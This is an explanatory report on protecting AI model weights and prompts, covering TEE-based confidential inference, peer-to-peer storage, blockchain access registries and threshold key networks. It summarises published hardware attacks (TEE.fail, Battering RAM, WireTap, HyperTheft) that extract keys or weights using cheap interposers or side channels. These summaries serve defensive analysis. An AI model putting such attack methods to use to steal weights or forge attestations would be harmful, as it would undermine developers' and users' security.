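In AI services, the secret is often the user's prompt. Microsoft's Azure Confidential AI Inferencing runs a language model inside a TDX virtual machine. According to Bicakci, it comes with a public policy that lists the approved versions of the model, software and system prompt (the model's standing instructions). Customers can compare the attestation with this policy before sending anything confidential.

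Anthropic has published a technical approach to confidential inference, which Bicakci describes as adding guarantees about the privacy of prompts and outputs. That doesn't mean Claude runs this way, and the ten measures Anthropic listed in February 2026 for protecting its weights don't include a TEE. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests too demanding for an iPhone and is designed to keep users' data from Apple itself. Apple owns both the model and the servers, so it has no outside operator to hide the weights from.

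The same hardware can protect weights and prompts together, since both are in the same protected memory. But protecting weights from a customer is much harder than protecting prompts from a host. A host such as Apple or Microsoft has a reputation to lose, and its data centres keep strangers away from the servers. A customer who runs someone else's model in their own building can open the server whenever they like, and has years to try to extract the weights.

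NVIDIA also markets its hardware for this harder case. Its *Confidential AI Solutions* says the protection extends to models installed on customers' premises and that proprietary models stay secure there. This is a supplier's claim about its product, and a convincing test would need a customer who was trying to get the weights out.

### Small devices and licences for one machine

Cameras, phones and factory machines pose the same problem as Bob's server but have much less memory. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs*, a study from October 2026, used Arm TrustZone, which divides a processor into a normal and a secure world. Before shipping a device, the developer burns a secret key into the chip's fuses, where only the secure world can read it, and encrypts the model with a key derived from it. The device can then decrypt and run the model without an internet connection, which is convenient in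 remote places but means that no broker can refuse the key later.

The researchers tested an image-recognition model of about 14 megabytes on a small NVIDIA computer, a Jetson AGX Orin. It ran about 6% slower in the secure world than outside it. That comparison leaves out most of the slowdown, because both versions ran in WebAssembly, a portable program format the researchers used to avoid rewriting the model for TrustZone. Ordinary code outside the TEE was about twice as fast as the protected version. The system also can't use the GPU or run several threads at once. The study is more relevant to cameras than to chatbots, because a 4 GB language model is about 280 times the size of the one they tested.

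In *Separating Intelligence from Inference*, Vinjam and Narukulla (2025) propose licences for language models that work on only one computer. A security chip in the customer's computer proves its identity to the developer's licensing server, which sends back the model key encrypted with that chip's public key. If the customer copies the encrypted weights and the licence to a second computer, that computer can't decrypt the key.

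Vinjam and Narukulla describe a design but report no test of it. It would prevent casual copying, but it seems weaker than they suggest against a determined owner. One of the chips they accept is the TPM 2.0, which is in most modern PCs. A TPM can protect a key, but it does not hide the computer's main memory, where the decrypted weights end up. An owner with full control of the computer could read them there and would no longer need a licence.

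To hide the weights as well, the computer would need a TEE that covers its GPU. Even some new AI machines lack one. NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a small desktop AI computer, does not support confidential computing, although its chip includes a Blackwell GPU, according to a thread on NVIDIA's forum, *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*.

### Attacks with cheap equipment

In autumn 2025, researchers published two attacks, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, on the CPU protection that all these server designs depend on. Both use an interposer, a small device that sits between the CPU and its memory modules, so someone has to open the server to install it.

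| | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|
| Type of memory | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer standard |
| Access needed | Physical | Physical |
| Equipment cost | About $50 | Under $1,000 |
| What it exposed | Data protected by Intel SGX, and the attestation of AMD SEV-SNP | Secret keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, including attestation keys |
| Intel's and AMD's position | Physical attacks are out of scope | Physical attacks are out of scope |

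Another attack from the same weeks, WireTap, matters most to blockchains that rely on TEEs.

SecurityWeek reports that researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology discovered the TEE.fail attack. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment for such an attack at around $170,000, which would have limited it to well-funded groups. According to The Hacker News (2025), the researchers built theirs from ordinary electronic parts and in some cases extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines. Memory encryption did not prevent this because the machines' CPUs always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, so an observer can find patterns without the key.

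The attestation keys are the most serious loss, because anyone who has one can sign statements as if they were the chip. The researchers forged a TDX attestation with nonsensical measurements, and it passed at Intel's highest trust level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. They also showed that stolen keys could undermine NVIDIA's protection, letting AI workloads run without a TEE while appearing to have one. If Bob did this, Alice's broker would receive a valid signature and the right measurement, so it would release the model key. Bob's server would then decrypt the weights into ordinary memory.

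If Alice's broker accepts any genuine Intel chip, a forger can use a key from any one server to pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one, without access to the server Alice has in mind. The broker can make this harder by accepting only particular chips in places that Alice has checked. This works well for a few data centres, but it doesn't stop Bob, because his chip would be on the list.

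None of the chip makers has offered a fix. AMD says in its notice, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), that it plans no mitigation because SEV-SNP was never meant to cover physical attacks. The forum post reports that Intel takes the same position, and that updating the chip's internal code could not fix the memory encryption.

NVIDIA's white paper is more ambitious. It lists interposers on DDR memory among the "basic physical attacks" that the protection should withstand, and excludes only "sophisticated" ones. The TEE.fail attack, which uses such an interposer, appeared about two months after the paper's latest version. It works because NVIDIA relies on Intel and AMD to protect the CPU's memory, a dependence that Thiergart and colleagues later criticised. The October 2026 study of small devices excludes both attacks by name, although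 the owner of a camera is well placed to open it.

Attackers have also broken TEEs without touching the machine. In 2023, CacheWarp defeated part of SEV-SNP's protection with software alone. In 2024, HyperTheft extracted model weights from a TEE by watching how the encrypted memory changed. In 2025, Google found a flaw in how AMD's chips check updates to their internal code that let malicious updates load. Chip makers can often fix such flaws, and because an attestation can include the firmware version, a broker can refuse any machine that hasn't installed the fix. But a flaw in how the chip encrypts its memory is likely to remain until the owner buys new hardware.

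### Whom the hardware keeps out

The hardware works best against people who reach a server only through its software. Normally, an intruder who has taken over a cloud company's systems, or one of the company's own administrators, could copy a customer's weights from memory or disk. With a TEE, both would find only encrypted data, as long as the approved software has no vulnerability and the firmware is up to date. A developer that rents GPUs from a host such as Fireworks, where intruders reached customers' unfinished models, gets much better protection from a TEE, which slows its work by a few per cent.

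A technician who can open the server could carry out the TEE.fail attack with equipment that costs less than many laptops, although using it takes rare skill. The chip can't prevent this, so the data centre has to rely on locks, cameras and a rule that nobody works alone. These measures help most when the operator is honest and worried about a few employees. They don't protect the weights from an operator who wants them, and a state's intelligence service could recruit the technician.

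Bob has unsupervised access to the server. If he runs an ordinary business, he probably doesn't want to attack his own equipment, and the TEE stops his staff from copying the weights to a memory stick. That may be enough protection for a model that competitors could match within a year. But if the weights are worth millions of dollars to him, a $1,000 device and an expert's time are a small investment. The model's owner would be safer keeping her best model on protected servers in a guarded data centre and sending Bob only a model whose loss she could accept.

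## What do peer-to-peer storage and a blockchain add?

Even with an encrypted file and protected hardware, Alice depends on several companies. A hub stores her file, a chip maker vouches for Bob's server, and someone runs the key broker. Any of them could go out of business, make a mistake or turn a customer away. Peer-to-peer storage reduces this dependence by letting many people's computers hold and share the same file. Similarly, a blockchain lets many computers keep copies of one list of transactions and follow common rules for adding to it. Several research projects combine the two to share AI models.

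### An address computed from the file

A web address gives a file's location, and whoever runs the server there can replace the file without changing the address. A content identifier (CID) instead identifies a file by its contents. According to Cloudflare's *Interplanetary File System (IPFS)*, a CID combines the file's hash with a code for the hash function used. Like any trustworthy hash, a CID lets Bob check a file he downloaded from a stranger.

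IPFS, the InterPlanetary File System, is a peer-to-peer network that uses these identifiers. When Alice adds a large file, her computer splits it into blocks, hashes each block and makes a list of the hashes. The file's CID comes from the hash of that list. When Bob wants the file, his computer first requests it from the computers (nodes) it is already connected to. If none of them has the file, it looks up the CID in a directory that the nodes divide among themselves. It then downloads the blocks, possibly from several nodes, and checks each one against its hash.

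BitTorrent, the older system that spread LLaMA in 2023, works much like IPFS, but its programs favour people who upload pieces in return. IEEE's *InterPlanetary File System* notes that IPFS does not enforce this exchange, so a file lasts only if a node's owner wants to keep it or someone pays for storage. Filecoin and Arweave are paid storage networks.

| System | Who holds the file | Who pays | Why the file might vanish |
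|---|---|---|---|
| BitTorrent | People who have downloaded it and still share it | The same people, in disk space and bandwidth | The last person with a full copy stops sharing |
| IPFS | Any node whose owner keeps a copy | The node's owner, or the customer of a hosting service | Nobody keeps a copy |
| Filecoin | Storage providers under contract | The customer, for a fixed period | The contract ends, or every provider fails |
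| Arweave | Storage providers | The uploader, once | The payments turn out not to cover the cost of storage |

### Files that vanish and files nobody can delete

An IPFS node normally deletes downloaded files after a while unless its owner "pins" them. If Alice's node has the only copy of her model and she switches the node off, nobody can fetch the file, even though its CID is still correct. Load Network makes this point in *IPFS Doesn’t Store Your Files* to promote a competing service, but the research paper *A Private IPFS Data Sanctuary for Verifiable Digital Collection Objects* (2026) also says that a CID alone does not make a file last.

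Many users pay a company to pin their files, which makes them dependent on a company again. One such service, Infura, no longer issues new access keys for IPFS, and only keys active in late 2024 still work, according to MetaMask's *How to pin IPFS files on Infura*.

*The Cloud Strikes Back* (Balduf, Keizer and colleagues, 2023) measured the IPFS network and found that it was significantly centralised, with many nodes on rented cloud machines. *Secure Web Objects* (2024) reports that about 95% of IPFS content had at least one copy in the cloud, and that the busiest 5% of nodes handled up to 95% of the traffic. The network relies on cloud companies far more than its design requires, although some of the content they hold may also have copies elsewhere and would remain available without them.

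Peer-to-peer storage also makes deletion difficult, because Alice can remove her model from her own node but not from nodes that have copied it. *Design and Evaluation of IPFS* (2022) describes a network that reached 152 countries, that anyone can join without permission, and where moderation remains a challenge. Hard-to-delete copies suit a developer who wants open weights to stay available even if a hub removes them.

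### Paying strangers to store a file

A customer who pays a stranger to store a file needs evidence that the stranger still has it. According to Filecoin's documentation, storage providers on its network must give two kinds of proof. With a proof of replication, a provider shows at the start that it has stored its own unique copy of the data, in an encoded form that takes time to produce. With a proof of spacetime, it shows later that it still has that copy by answering questions about randomly chosen parts. A provider that deleted the copy would have to fetch and encode the data again for every check, which would cost more than keeping the copy.

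Filecoin's *storage proving* explains that the network checks every 32 or 64 GiB storage unit once a day, so Alice's terabyte would need at least 15 daily checks. A provider that misses a proof forfeits a deposit. Under rules dating from March 2023, contracts last 180 to 540 days, so someone has to renew them to keep the file. A newer service, Filecoin Onchain Cloud, stores two copies with separate providers by default and stops paying if the proofs stop. It charges $2.50 per TiB per month for each copy, or about $4.55 a month for two copies of Alice's terabyte.

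Arweave instead charges once and aims to store the file permanently. This relies on storage continuing to get cheaper, so that the original payment can cover the cost for decades. Permanent storage is a poor choice for a file that Alice might later want to withdraw.

Storage proofs show that a provider has the data, but not that it will send the file quickly, that it will delete the file when the contract ends, or that it hasn't read the file. Oasis' *Decentralized Storage* warns that any node holding data on networks such as Filecoin and Arweave can read it, and that storing data there is "essentially, like publishing it". Oasis sells a privacy service, but the warning is correct for anything the owner did not encrypt beforehand, so if Alice uploads her weights unencrypted, she is effectively publishing them.

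These networks can also be slow. *ScatSpotter* (Crall, 2024) reports the time taken to transfer a published set of 42 GB of photographs, with five transfers for each of several methods. Hugging Face took about 8 minutes on average, BitTorrent 8.4 hours and IPFS 10.7 hours, and the IPFS transfers ranged from 1.8 to 24.6 hours. The comparison favours Hugging Face, which sent one compressed file while the other two sent thousands of separate photos. Copying the separate photos directly between two computers took about four times as long as copying the compressed file, so this explains only part of the difference. At the average IPFS speed, 1 terabyte would take more than 10 days. A popular model in a few large files would probably transfer faster, because more people would be sharing it.

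### What a public ledger does

A blockchain such as Ethereum is a public ledger that puts transactions in one order everybody can agree on. Each block of transactions contains the hash of the block before it, so changing an old entry would change every later hash, and other participants would notice. Ethereum also runs programs called smart contracts. Every node can run the same contract on the same inputs and check that it gets the same result, so nobody has to trust one operator to apply the rules.

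This method of checking also prevents a public ledger from storing a key secretly. Suppose Alice writes a contract that gives her model key to anyone who pays $1,000. The contract has to contain the key to hand it over. Every node needs the contract's full contents to check that it ran correctly, so anyone who runs a node can read the key without paying. Ethereum's main programming language lets Alice mark a value as "private", but this only stops other contracts from reading it.

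A model's owner can put an encrypted secret on the ledger, but someone has to keep the decryption key elsewhere. Oasis runs contracts inside trusted execution environments (TEEs), isolated areas of a processor that can hold keys and enforce rules such as an expiry date. The secrecy then depends on the chip, and an attack on the chip, such as TEE.fail, can break it. Other projects divide the key among a network of independent holders.

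### Why the weights stay off the chain

Cost also rules out storing weights on Ethereum. Users pay for each operation by the amount of gas it uses, a unit of work whose price changes with demand. CoinLab's *Ethereum gas fees explained* reports that writing to a new 32-byte storage slot uses 22,100 gas. On 26 November 2026, the median price was 0.062 gwei (billionths of an ether) per unit of gas, and one ether cost about $1,692.

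1. One terabyte divided by 32 bytes is 31.25 billion slots.
2. At 22,100 gas each, they need about 691 trillion gas.
3. At 0.062 gwei, that comes to about 42,800 ether, or $72 million.

Alice could not buy the storage at that price. *Building on Ethereum in 2026* gives a limit of 60 million gas per block. With a block every 12 seconds, storing her model would fill every block for about 4.4 years. Ethereum also raises its base fee by an eighth after every full block, so after 20 minutes of full blocks the fee would be more than 100,000 times as high. A single transaction can use at most about 16.8 million gas, enough to store only 24 kilobytes. Ethereum has cheaper places for permanent data than a contract's storage, but a terabyte would still fill every block for months.

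These fees are unusually low, and some gas costs may soon change. An upgrade with new gas prices is due to reach a test network in mid-December (Chowdhary, 2026, *Ethereum Sets Glamsterdam Hoodi Activation for Dec. 15*). No plausible change in either would make it sensible to store a terabyte this way.

Even a list of who may open which file can be too big to store on a blockchain. *A scaling distributed access control model for blockchain-based file storage systems* (2025) points out that a million files and 1,000 users make a billion possible permissions. Its system keeps the full lists on ordinary storage machines and puts only one hash per user on the ledger. To open a file, a user presents a short proof that the file is on the list with that hash. This lets the ledger protect the list from tampering without storing it.

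### Registries of models

Model registries also keep the weights in ordinary or peer-to-peer storage and a short record with the CID on the ledger. In *Decentralized Weather Forecasting via Distributed Machine Learning and Blockchain-Based Model Validation* (2025), participants store trained models on IPFS, and a smart contract tracks the models' scores and each participant's role and reputation. The researchers ran the system on Ganache, a program that simulates a blockchain on one computer. This tested the contract's logic, but not how the system would work among organisations that distrust one another.

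A registry can show that someone registered a certain file at a certain time, but not that they trained the model or had any right to it. If a thief registers Alice's model before she does, the ledger will list the thief's claim as the earlier one.

### One protocol from start to finish

*Confidential Model Sharing Protocol for Distributed Transfer Learning and Blockchain-Governed Access* (Ali, Tiberti and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol for organisations that build on one another's models without fully trusting each other. The protocol combines encryption, IPFS and an Ethereum contract. Suppose Alice wants to use it to share a model with Bob.

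1. Alice's computer picks a random 32-byte model key and encrypts the weights with AES-GCM, a standard symmetric method that also detects changes to the file. The model key stays on her computer.
2. She signs the hash of the encrypted package with her private key, and adds the signature and her public key to the package.
3. She uploads the package to IPFS and receives its CID.
4. She registers the CID in a smart contract, along with her blockchain address and a description of the model. The description includes the model's purpose, its version, the permitted uses and the earlier model, if any, that it came from.
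5. Bob searches the registry, finds the model and sends the contract a request with his public key. The contract records his address and the time.
6. Alice sees the request and decides whether to approve it. If she does, her computer creates a one-time key pair. It combines the one-time private key with Bob's public key to get a shared secret, and uses that secret to wrap the model key.
7. She posts the wrapped key and the one-time public key to the contract, which records that she has granted Bob access.
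8. Bob's computer combines the one-time public key with his own private key, which gives the same shared secret, and unwraps the model key.
9. He downloads the package from IPFS, checks Alice's signature and decrypts the weights.

If Bob then fine-tunes the model, he can register his version and name Alice's as its parent, so that others can trace where it came from. But the contract can't make him do so. He could register the new model without a parent, or not register it at all.

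As with a signed model on a hub, Bob also has to know which public key or blockchain address is really Alice's.

### What the tests measured

Ali and colleagues ran the protocol 30 times with files of about 24 to 100 megabytes, averaging 61. Encryption took a median of 45 milliseconds, signing 89 and decryption 35. Wrapping the key took about 1.5 milliseconds, and would take no longer for a terabyte model because the key is the same size. The slowest step was uploading to IPFS, which took a median of 330 milliseconds.

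Sending 61 megabytes in 330 milliseconds works out to more than 180 megabytes a second. This suggests the researchers mainly measured how fast a computer adds a file to its own IPFS node, not how fast the file reaches anyone else. They did not report how long Bob's download took, but at the average IPFS speed Crall measured, it would take about a minute.

The test files were also tiny compared with a leading model. AES-GCM can encrypt at most about 69 gigabytes in one operation, so Alice would have to split her terabyte into at least 15 parts and encrypt each separately. This is easy, but the tests didn't cover it.

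The researchers measured the gas on Sepolia, a public test network for Ethereum. The last column gives the cost on Ethereum itself at the fee and price that CoinLab reported in late November.

| Action | Who sends it | Transactions measured | Average gas | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register a model | Alice | 41 | 347,795 | 3.6 cents |
| Request access | Bob | 11 | 328,858 | 3.4 cents |
| Grant access | Alice | 5 | 635,524 | 6.7 cents |

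A grant costs the most because the contract stores the wrapped key. The average for grants comes from only five transactions, but the figure on a second test network was almost the same, at 632,142 gas. Ali and colleagues put the cost of a grant higher, at $2.23, because the gas price on Sepolia and the price of ether were higher when they ran their tests. At either price, the ledger's cost is trivial for a model worth protecting.

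### Which part protects what

| Property | What supplies it |
|---|---|
| Outsiders can't read the weights | AES-GCM, and Alice's care with the model key |
| Only Bob can open the key that Alice sends him | Key wrapping, and Bob's care with his private key |
| Nobody can alter the file unnoticed | The signature and the CID |
| Bob can still download the file if Alice's computer is off | Other IPFS nodes that keep a copy |
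| Only approved people get the key | Alice, who decides on each request |
| Everyone can see who received access, and when | The blockchain |

Almost all the security in this protocol comes from the same tools Alice used to send Bob a wrapped key directly. The blockchain does not make the weights any more secret.

### When something goes wrong

Alice has to approve each request and wrap the key on her own computer, so new requests have to wait whenever she is unavailable. If she dies or loses the model key, nobody new can ever get access. The contract can't replace her because it can't hold the key. Alice could leave a server running to approve requests automatically, but then she would be operating a key broker again, with the same risk that someone breaks into it.

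Bob can leak the model as easily as any other encrypted file. Even if the registry lists the model as "inference-only", meaning he may run it but not retrain it, nothing on his computer enforces this. If the weights appear online, the ledger gives Alice a list of everyone who had access, but she can't tell which of them leaked the file, since they all received the same weights.

Ali and colleagues' protocol has no step for revocation. Alice could add a function that marks Bob's grant as cancelled, but he would still have the model key. Even if he deleted it, he could recover it years later from the wrapped key, which stays on the ledger. A thief who stole Bob's private key could do the same, without breaking into Alice's computer or finding Bob's copy of the model. If Alice had sent Bob the wrapped key in a private message instead, the thief would have needed to find that message too. Wrapped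 keys on a public ledger also have to withstand any future advance in code-breaking.

If she shuts Bob out of her next version by changing the key, she has to record a new grant for everyone else. With 999 other customers, that would cost about $67 at the late-November price.

The ledger also lets anyone see which addresses asked for which model, when they asked and whether Alice approved the request. Addresses don't contain names, but people often reveal who they are by using the same address elsewhere. A competitor could count Alice's customers, and a thief could use these records to decide whose computer to attack.

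IPFS also reveals downloads. *Monitoring Data Requests in Decentralized Data Storage Systems* (2021) shows how an observer can record which node requested which CID and when. In *What's inside a node?* (2023), researchers modified a single node to stay connected to about 4,000 others, roughly a fifth of the network's active nodes. For 24 hours, they could observe about 20% of the network's requests and download the same files. Ctrl.blog's *How a Hypercore P2P innovation could bring more privacy to IPFS* notes that directory lookups in BitTorrent are just as visible. Alice should therefore assume that strangers have her encrypted file and know who else downloaded it.

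### A signed log and a rented disk

Alice could get most of the same benefits with more ordinary tools. She could put the encrypted file in cloud storage, send Bob the wrapped key privately and record each grant in a signed log. IBM's *Flexible pricing* lists cloud storage from $10 per terabyte per month, including downloads. This is about twice Filecoin's price for two copies, but the difference is less than $6 a month for one terabyte. IBM could delete the file or close Alice's account, so she would want a second copy with another company.

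Each entry in the log would contain the hash of the one before, as in a blockchain. If Alice changed an old entry, Bob could detect it by comparing the log with a hash he had saved. She could still show Bob one version and Carol another, but independent witnesses can expose this by signing the latest hash and comparing what they have seen. It is harder to prevent her from leaving out an entry, because she still decides what goes in.

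A public blockchain deals with both problems, since she doesn't control it. Bob can record his request whether or not she wants him to, and everyone sees the same list. This matters when the parties disagree about who should keep the records. Suppose five hospitals take turns improving a diagnostic model and agree to share its income according to who contributed which version. None of them wants a competitor to keep the records, and they can't agree on an outside company. A blockchain would give them a single record of what happened in what order, and a smart contract could divide the payments by rules that all five can check. They could also use a blockchain open only to members, which would hide their dealings from the public but require them to agree on who can join.

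Even then, a contract can enforce only the rules it can check. If Bob pays in advance, Alice could post random bytes instead of the wrapped key, and this contract could not detect the substitution. The hospitals would still need a way to settle disputes about whether a key worked, whether a version improved the model and who trained that version.

A company that sells its own model has less use for a ledger. Its customers already rely on it to send the right weights, and it has to manage the keys however it keeps records. If a customer wants proof that it was granted access, the company can send a signed receipt, which costs nothing and doesn't reveal the customer's identity to competitors.

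## Can a network of independent key holders replace a trusted gatekeeper?

A public smart contract can contain the rule for who may open Alice's model, but it can't hold the key. In Ali and colleagues' protocol, Alice therefore keeps the key and answers each request herself. She could instead hire a company to run a key broker, but that company could then open the model itself or turn her customers away. Several blockchain projects split the key among organisations that each check the contract's rule, and a customer gets access only if enough of them agree.

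### Splitting a key among three people

Most of these systems build on secret sharing, a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 42, and Alice wants any two of three people to be able to recover it. She picks a random number, say 5, and draws the line y = 42 + 5x. Dana gets the line's height at x = 1, which is 47. Erik gets the height at x = 2, which is 52, and Farah gets the height at x = 3, which is 57.

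Dana and Erik can work out that the line rises by 5 at each step, so at x = 0 its height must be 42. Dana alone has one point, and a line through one point can have any height at x = 0. Real systems use far larger numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime, so that a single share gives no information about the key. To require k people instead of two, Alice uses a curve with k − 1 random numbers:

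y = key + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹

Any k points determine the curve, while fewer leave every key equally likely.

If Dana and Erik combined their shares on one computer, a thief could steal the whole key from it. In threshold decryption, each holder instead uses its share to calculate a partial result for one request, and the customer combines the partial results. Hacking Distributed's *Decentralize Your Secrets with CHURP* (2019) explains that the holders never have to reassemble the key. They can also generate their shares jointly, so nobody has the whole key even at the start.

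When a holder leaves, the others can refresh the shares without changing the key. If they add the line y = 2x to the old one, the shares become 49, 56 and 63, which still give 42. An old share no longer works with a new one, so Dana's old 47 and Erik's new 56 would give 38. But if Dana and Erik both keep their old shares, they can still recover 42. Threshold Network's *Mainnet Trust Model Foundation* acknowledges this problem in the network's own service, where nodes that leave a group don't automatically delete their key material. Replacing them can therefore increase the number of people able to collude.

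### One request, from rule to key

Seal, a service from Mysten Labs, connects key holders to a contract that contains the access rules. The contract is on Sui, a blockchain that Mysten Labs also develops. The encrypted files can be stored anywhere, including on Walrus, a related peer-to-peer storage network.

Seal uses identity-based encryption, in which a user can encrypt data for any label, but only the holders of a master key can produce the private key for that label. Sui's *Seal Design* and Mysten Labs' *Seal* (2026) describe how this works. Suppose eight organisations share the master key and any five of them can together produce a private key.

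1. Alice encrypts the weights with a random 32-byte model key and uploads the file.
2. She publishes a contract with her rule, for example that the requester must own a licence she sells on the blockchain.
3. She encrypts the model key for a label made up of the contract's address and the model's name. This takes only the committee's public key, so she doesn't have to contact its members.
4. Bob buys a licence and sends a signed request with a one-time public key.
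5. Each member has a Sui node run Alice's rule against the current state of the blockchain. This is a trial run that changes nothing on the ledger and costs no fee.
6. If Bob passes, each member uses its share to calculate part of the label's private key, and encrypts that part under Bob's one-time key.
7. A gateway server, called the aggregator, combines five parts into one encrypted result, which it cannot read.
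8. Bob decrypts the result, recovers the model key and opens the weights.

Alice has nothing to do after the third step, so she can sell licences without being online. Bob still receives the model key and can leak it or the weights. To prevent that, Alice could write a rule that approves only a server whose TEE attests that it is running her software. Bob would then never hold the key, as long as he could not break the hardware's protections. Mysten Labs describes TEEs that obtain Seal keys in this way.

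### Converting a wrapped key without reading it

Any five committee members could open Alice's model without asking her. Proxy re-encryption avoids this by giving the network a key that can convert encrypted files but not decrypt them. *NuCypher KMS* (2017) proposed such a network for sharing private data.

A toy version uses only addition. Alice's private key is 9, Bob's is 15 and the model key is 60. Alice stores the model key as 60 + 9 = 69. To approve Bob, she gives the network a conversion key, 15 − 9 = 6. When Bob asks for the model, the network adds 6 to 69 and sends him 75. He subtracts 15 to get 60. The network has handled 69, 6 and 75, but can't work out the model key from them. Real schemes replace addition with operations that are very hard to reverse, and Alice can create a conversion key from Bob's public key without knowing his private one. NuCypher uses a scheme called Umbral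 that also splits each conversion key, so several nodes have to take part.

This makes updates easier. If Alice releases a new version to 1,000 customers, she encrypts its model key once, under her own public key, and the network converts the encrypted key for each customer. In Ali and colleagues' protocol, she would have to wrap the key 1,000 times. To keep Bob out of the new version, she tells the nodes to delete his conversion key, and nobody else's access changes.

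Bob and the network can still cheat together. In the toy version, he subtracts the conversion key from his private key to get Alice's private key (15 − 6 = 9), which opens everything she has stored. Real schemes vary in how well they resist this. Alice also has to be online to approve each new customer, so proxy re-encryption suits a developer who knows who her customers are. A developer who wants to sell automatically to strangers needs a committee that can apply a rule without her.

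### What the holders have to get right

Alice's choice of threshold is a compromise between secrecy and availability. Threshold Network gives the example of 32 nodes, any 16 of which can decrypt together. The other 15 can't decrypt if 17 refuse to collude, but customers can't get a key when 17 are offline.

A committee can be far more reliable than a single server, and far harder to compromise, if its members fail independently. Suppose a committee needs any five of its eight members to release a key, and each member is offline 1% of the time. The committee is unavailable only when at least four members are offline at once, which happens for about 21 seconds a year. A single server that is offline 1% of the time is down for more than three and a half days a year. Now suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of getting any one member's share of the key. The chance of getting at least five shares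 is about 1 in 65,000. But if there is also a 1% chance that one software flaw exposes all eight members, the attacker's overall chance rises to about 1 in 100, and adding members with the same flaw doesn't reduce it.

The members also have to know what is on the blockchain. Sui's documentation says users have to trust the Sui nodes that evaluate the rules, because a member who gets a false answer will approve the wrong person. According to Threshold Network's *Mainnet Trust Disclosure (Provider Answers)*, most of the network's operators got their blockchain data from a company such as Infura or Alchemy instead of running their own Ethereum nodes. The same page warns that some groups would contain enough nodes with the same provider for one false answer to be accepted. If two-thirds of nodes used one provider, a random group of 32 would have about 21 of them, and only 16 have to agree.

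Alice also cannot easily confirm that the holders are separate organisations. Threshold Network's *TACo Transitioning to New Home* describes the independence of the network's nodes as "observable, but not provable". One person can run several nodes under different names, and several companies can have the same owner.

If five members collude, Alice may never find out. They can combine their shares on a private computer and decrypt a copy of her file without sending anything to the blockchain. The reward can also be much larger than the value of her model, because Seal's committee uses one master key for every application, so the five could decrypt everything encrypted to it.

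Alice also has to protect her own account on the blockchain. If she can update her contract, a thief with her signing key can change the rule and approve himself. Everyone could see the change, but he would already have the model key.

### Who holds the keys today

The three best-documented services of this kind have developed very differently.

| Service | Key holders | How many have to agree | Status |
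|---|---|---|---|
| Seal's committee | Eight named organisations | Five | On Sui's main network since June 2026 |
| Lit Protocol | Seven operators until spring 2026, now a TEE | More than two-thirds under the old design | Key-sharing network replaced |
| Threshold Network's TACo | 95 nodes in February 2024, in groups of at least 30 | Set for each group | Moving to a separate network |

Ruby Nodes (2026) lists itself, Mysten Labs, Unconfirmed Labs, H2O Nodes, Natsai, Triton One, NodeInfra and Overclock as the members of Seal's committee. Alice can combine the committee with key servers that single companies run, and require several of these to agree. But Sui's *Seal pricing* names eight approved providers of such servers on the main network, seven of which are also on the committee. A combination could therefore involve fewer separate organisations than it appears to.

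Ruby Nodes customers normally reach the committee through an aggregator that Mysten Labs runs, and they need credentials from Mysten Labs to use it. The aggregator can't read keys, but if it goes down or refuses a customer, that customer can't get any keys, even though Ruby Nodes advertises "zero single points of failure". Anyone can run another aggregator, according to Sui's *Aggregator Server*, but they would need access credentials from the committee's members.

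Lit Protocol gave up splitting keys. In its older design, each node checked the rule and supplied a share of the key, and a user needed more than two-thirds of the shares. Lit Protocol's *Now Live* reports that seven operators generated the keys for its last network of this kind, Naga, on 17 December 2025. Lit then scheduled Naga to shut down on 25 March 2026. The company said that coordinating several nodes for every operation made the service slower, more expensive and harder to expand.

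Lit's replacement holds the root key in a TEE. Contracts on the Base blockchain list who can use which keys and which versions of Lit's software are approved, and a machine running any other version gets no keys. According to Lit Protocol's *How it works*, a group of signatories controlled by Lit approves new versions. This arrangement is more like a company's key broker with public rules and checkable software than a network of independent holders. Lit Protocol's *Lit V3 Is Live* gives a price of one cent per second of computing, so a customer's request for a model key could cost a cent.

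TACo (Threshold Access Control) still splits keys, but its organisation has been unsettled. In early 2025, *TIP-100* proposed that TACo leave Threshold Network, whose main business is a Bitcoin service. *Beta Staker Expansion (TIP-067) Compensation Adjustment* scheduled the move to finish in the third quarter of 2025. TACo's documentation, as stored in June 2026, still describes a working service but doesn't make clear how many nodes it now has.

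The same 2025 compensation proposal shows how node counts can exaggerate independence. Three companies, Boar, P2P and Staked, each ran six TACo nodes, so the network had fewer operators than nodes. If it had 95 nodes, a random group of 32 would contain about six of their 18, well short of 16, so these companies' nodes alone were probably not a danger.

None of the three services documents a case of a developer using it to protect model weights. Walrus' *From Public to Private* promotes Seal for uses including data marketplaces and confidential AI agents. The method would work for weights, because the holders handle only a short key however large the file is. But Sui's *What is Seal?* advises against using Seal for highly sensitive data, which would presumably include the weights of a leading closed model.

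### Contracts that run inside protected hardware

Confidential blockchains, such as Sapphire from Oasis, run contracts inside TEEs, so a contract can hold a key. An extension to Sapphire called Liquefaction keeps the key inside the TEE permanently and uses it only when a request meets the owner's conditions. Oasis says the conditions are hidden too, so an observer learns whether the contract granted access but not why.

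This design can be faster than a committee because the key is already inside the machine that runs the contract. But a confidential blockchain has to give many TEEs access to the same secrets so that many machines can run the same contracts, which means an attacker may need to break only one TEE.

In 2022, university researchers used a known flaw in Intel's processors to extract from a single node the master key of Secret Network, a confidential blockchain built on Intel's SGX. An attacker with that key could have decrypted every private transaction made since the network introduced private contracts. The developers stopped new nodes from joining while they dealt with the flaw, but no repair could protect the existing records, because anyone could already have copied them from the public ledger. The developers also could not rule out that someone else had extracted the key earlier.

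Three years later, the WireTap attack worked even on patched processors. Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology and Purdue University used a cheap interposer, as in TEE.fail, to extract the key that SGX uses for attestation. An attacker with that key can join a network with an unprotected machine and receive its secrets. The researchers showed that this would expose confidential data on Secret Network and on Phala, a similar network. On a third network, Crust, it would let storage providers collect payment for files they didn't have. On some of these networks, anyone can run a node at home, which makes physical access easy.

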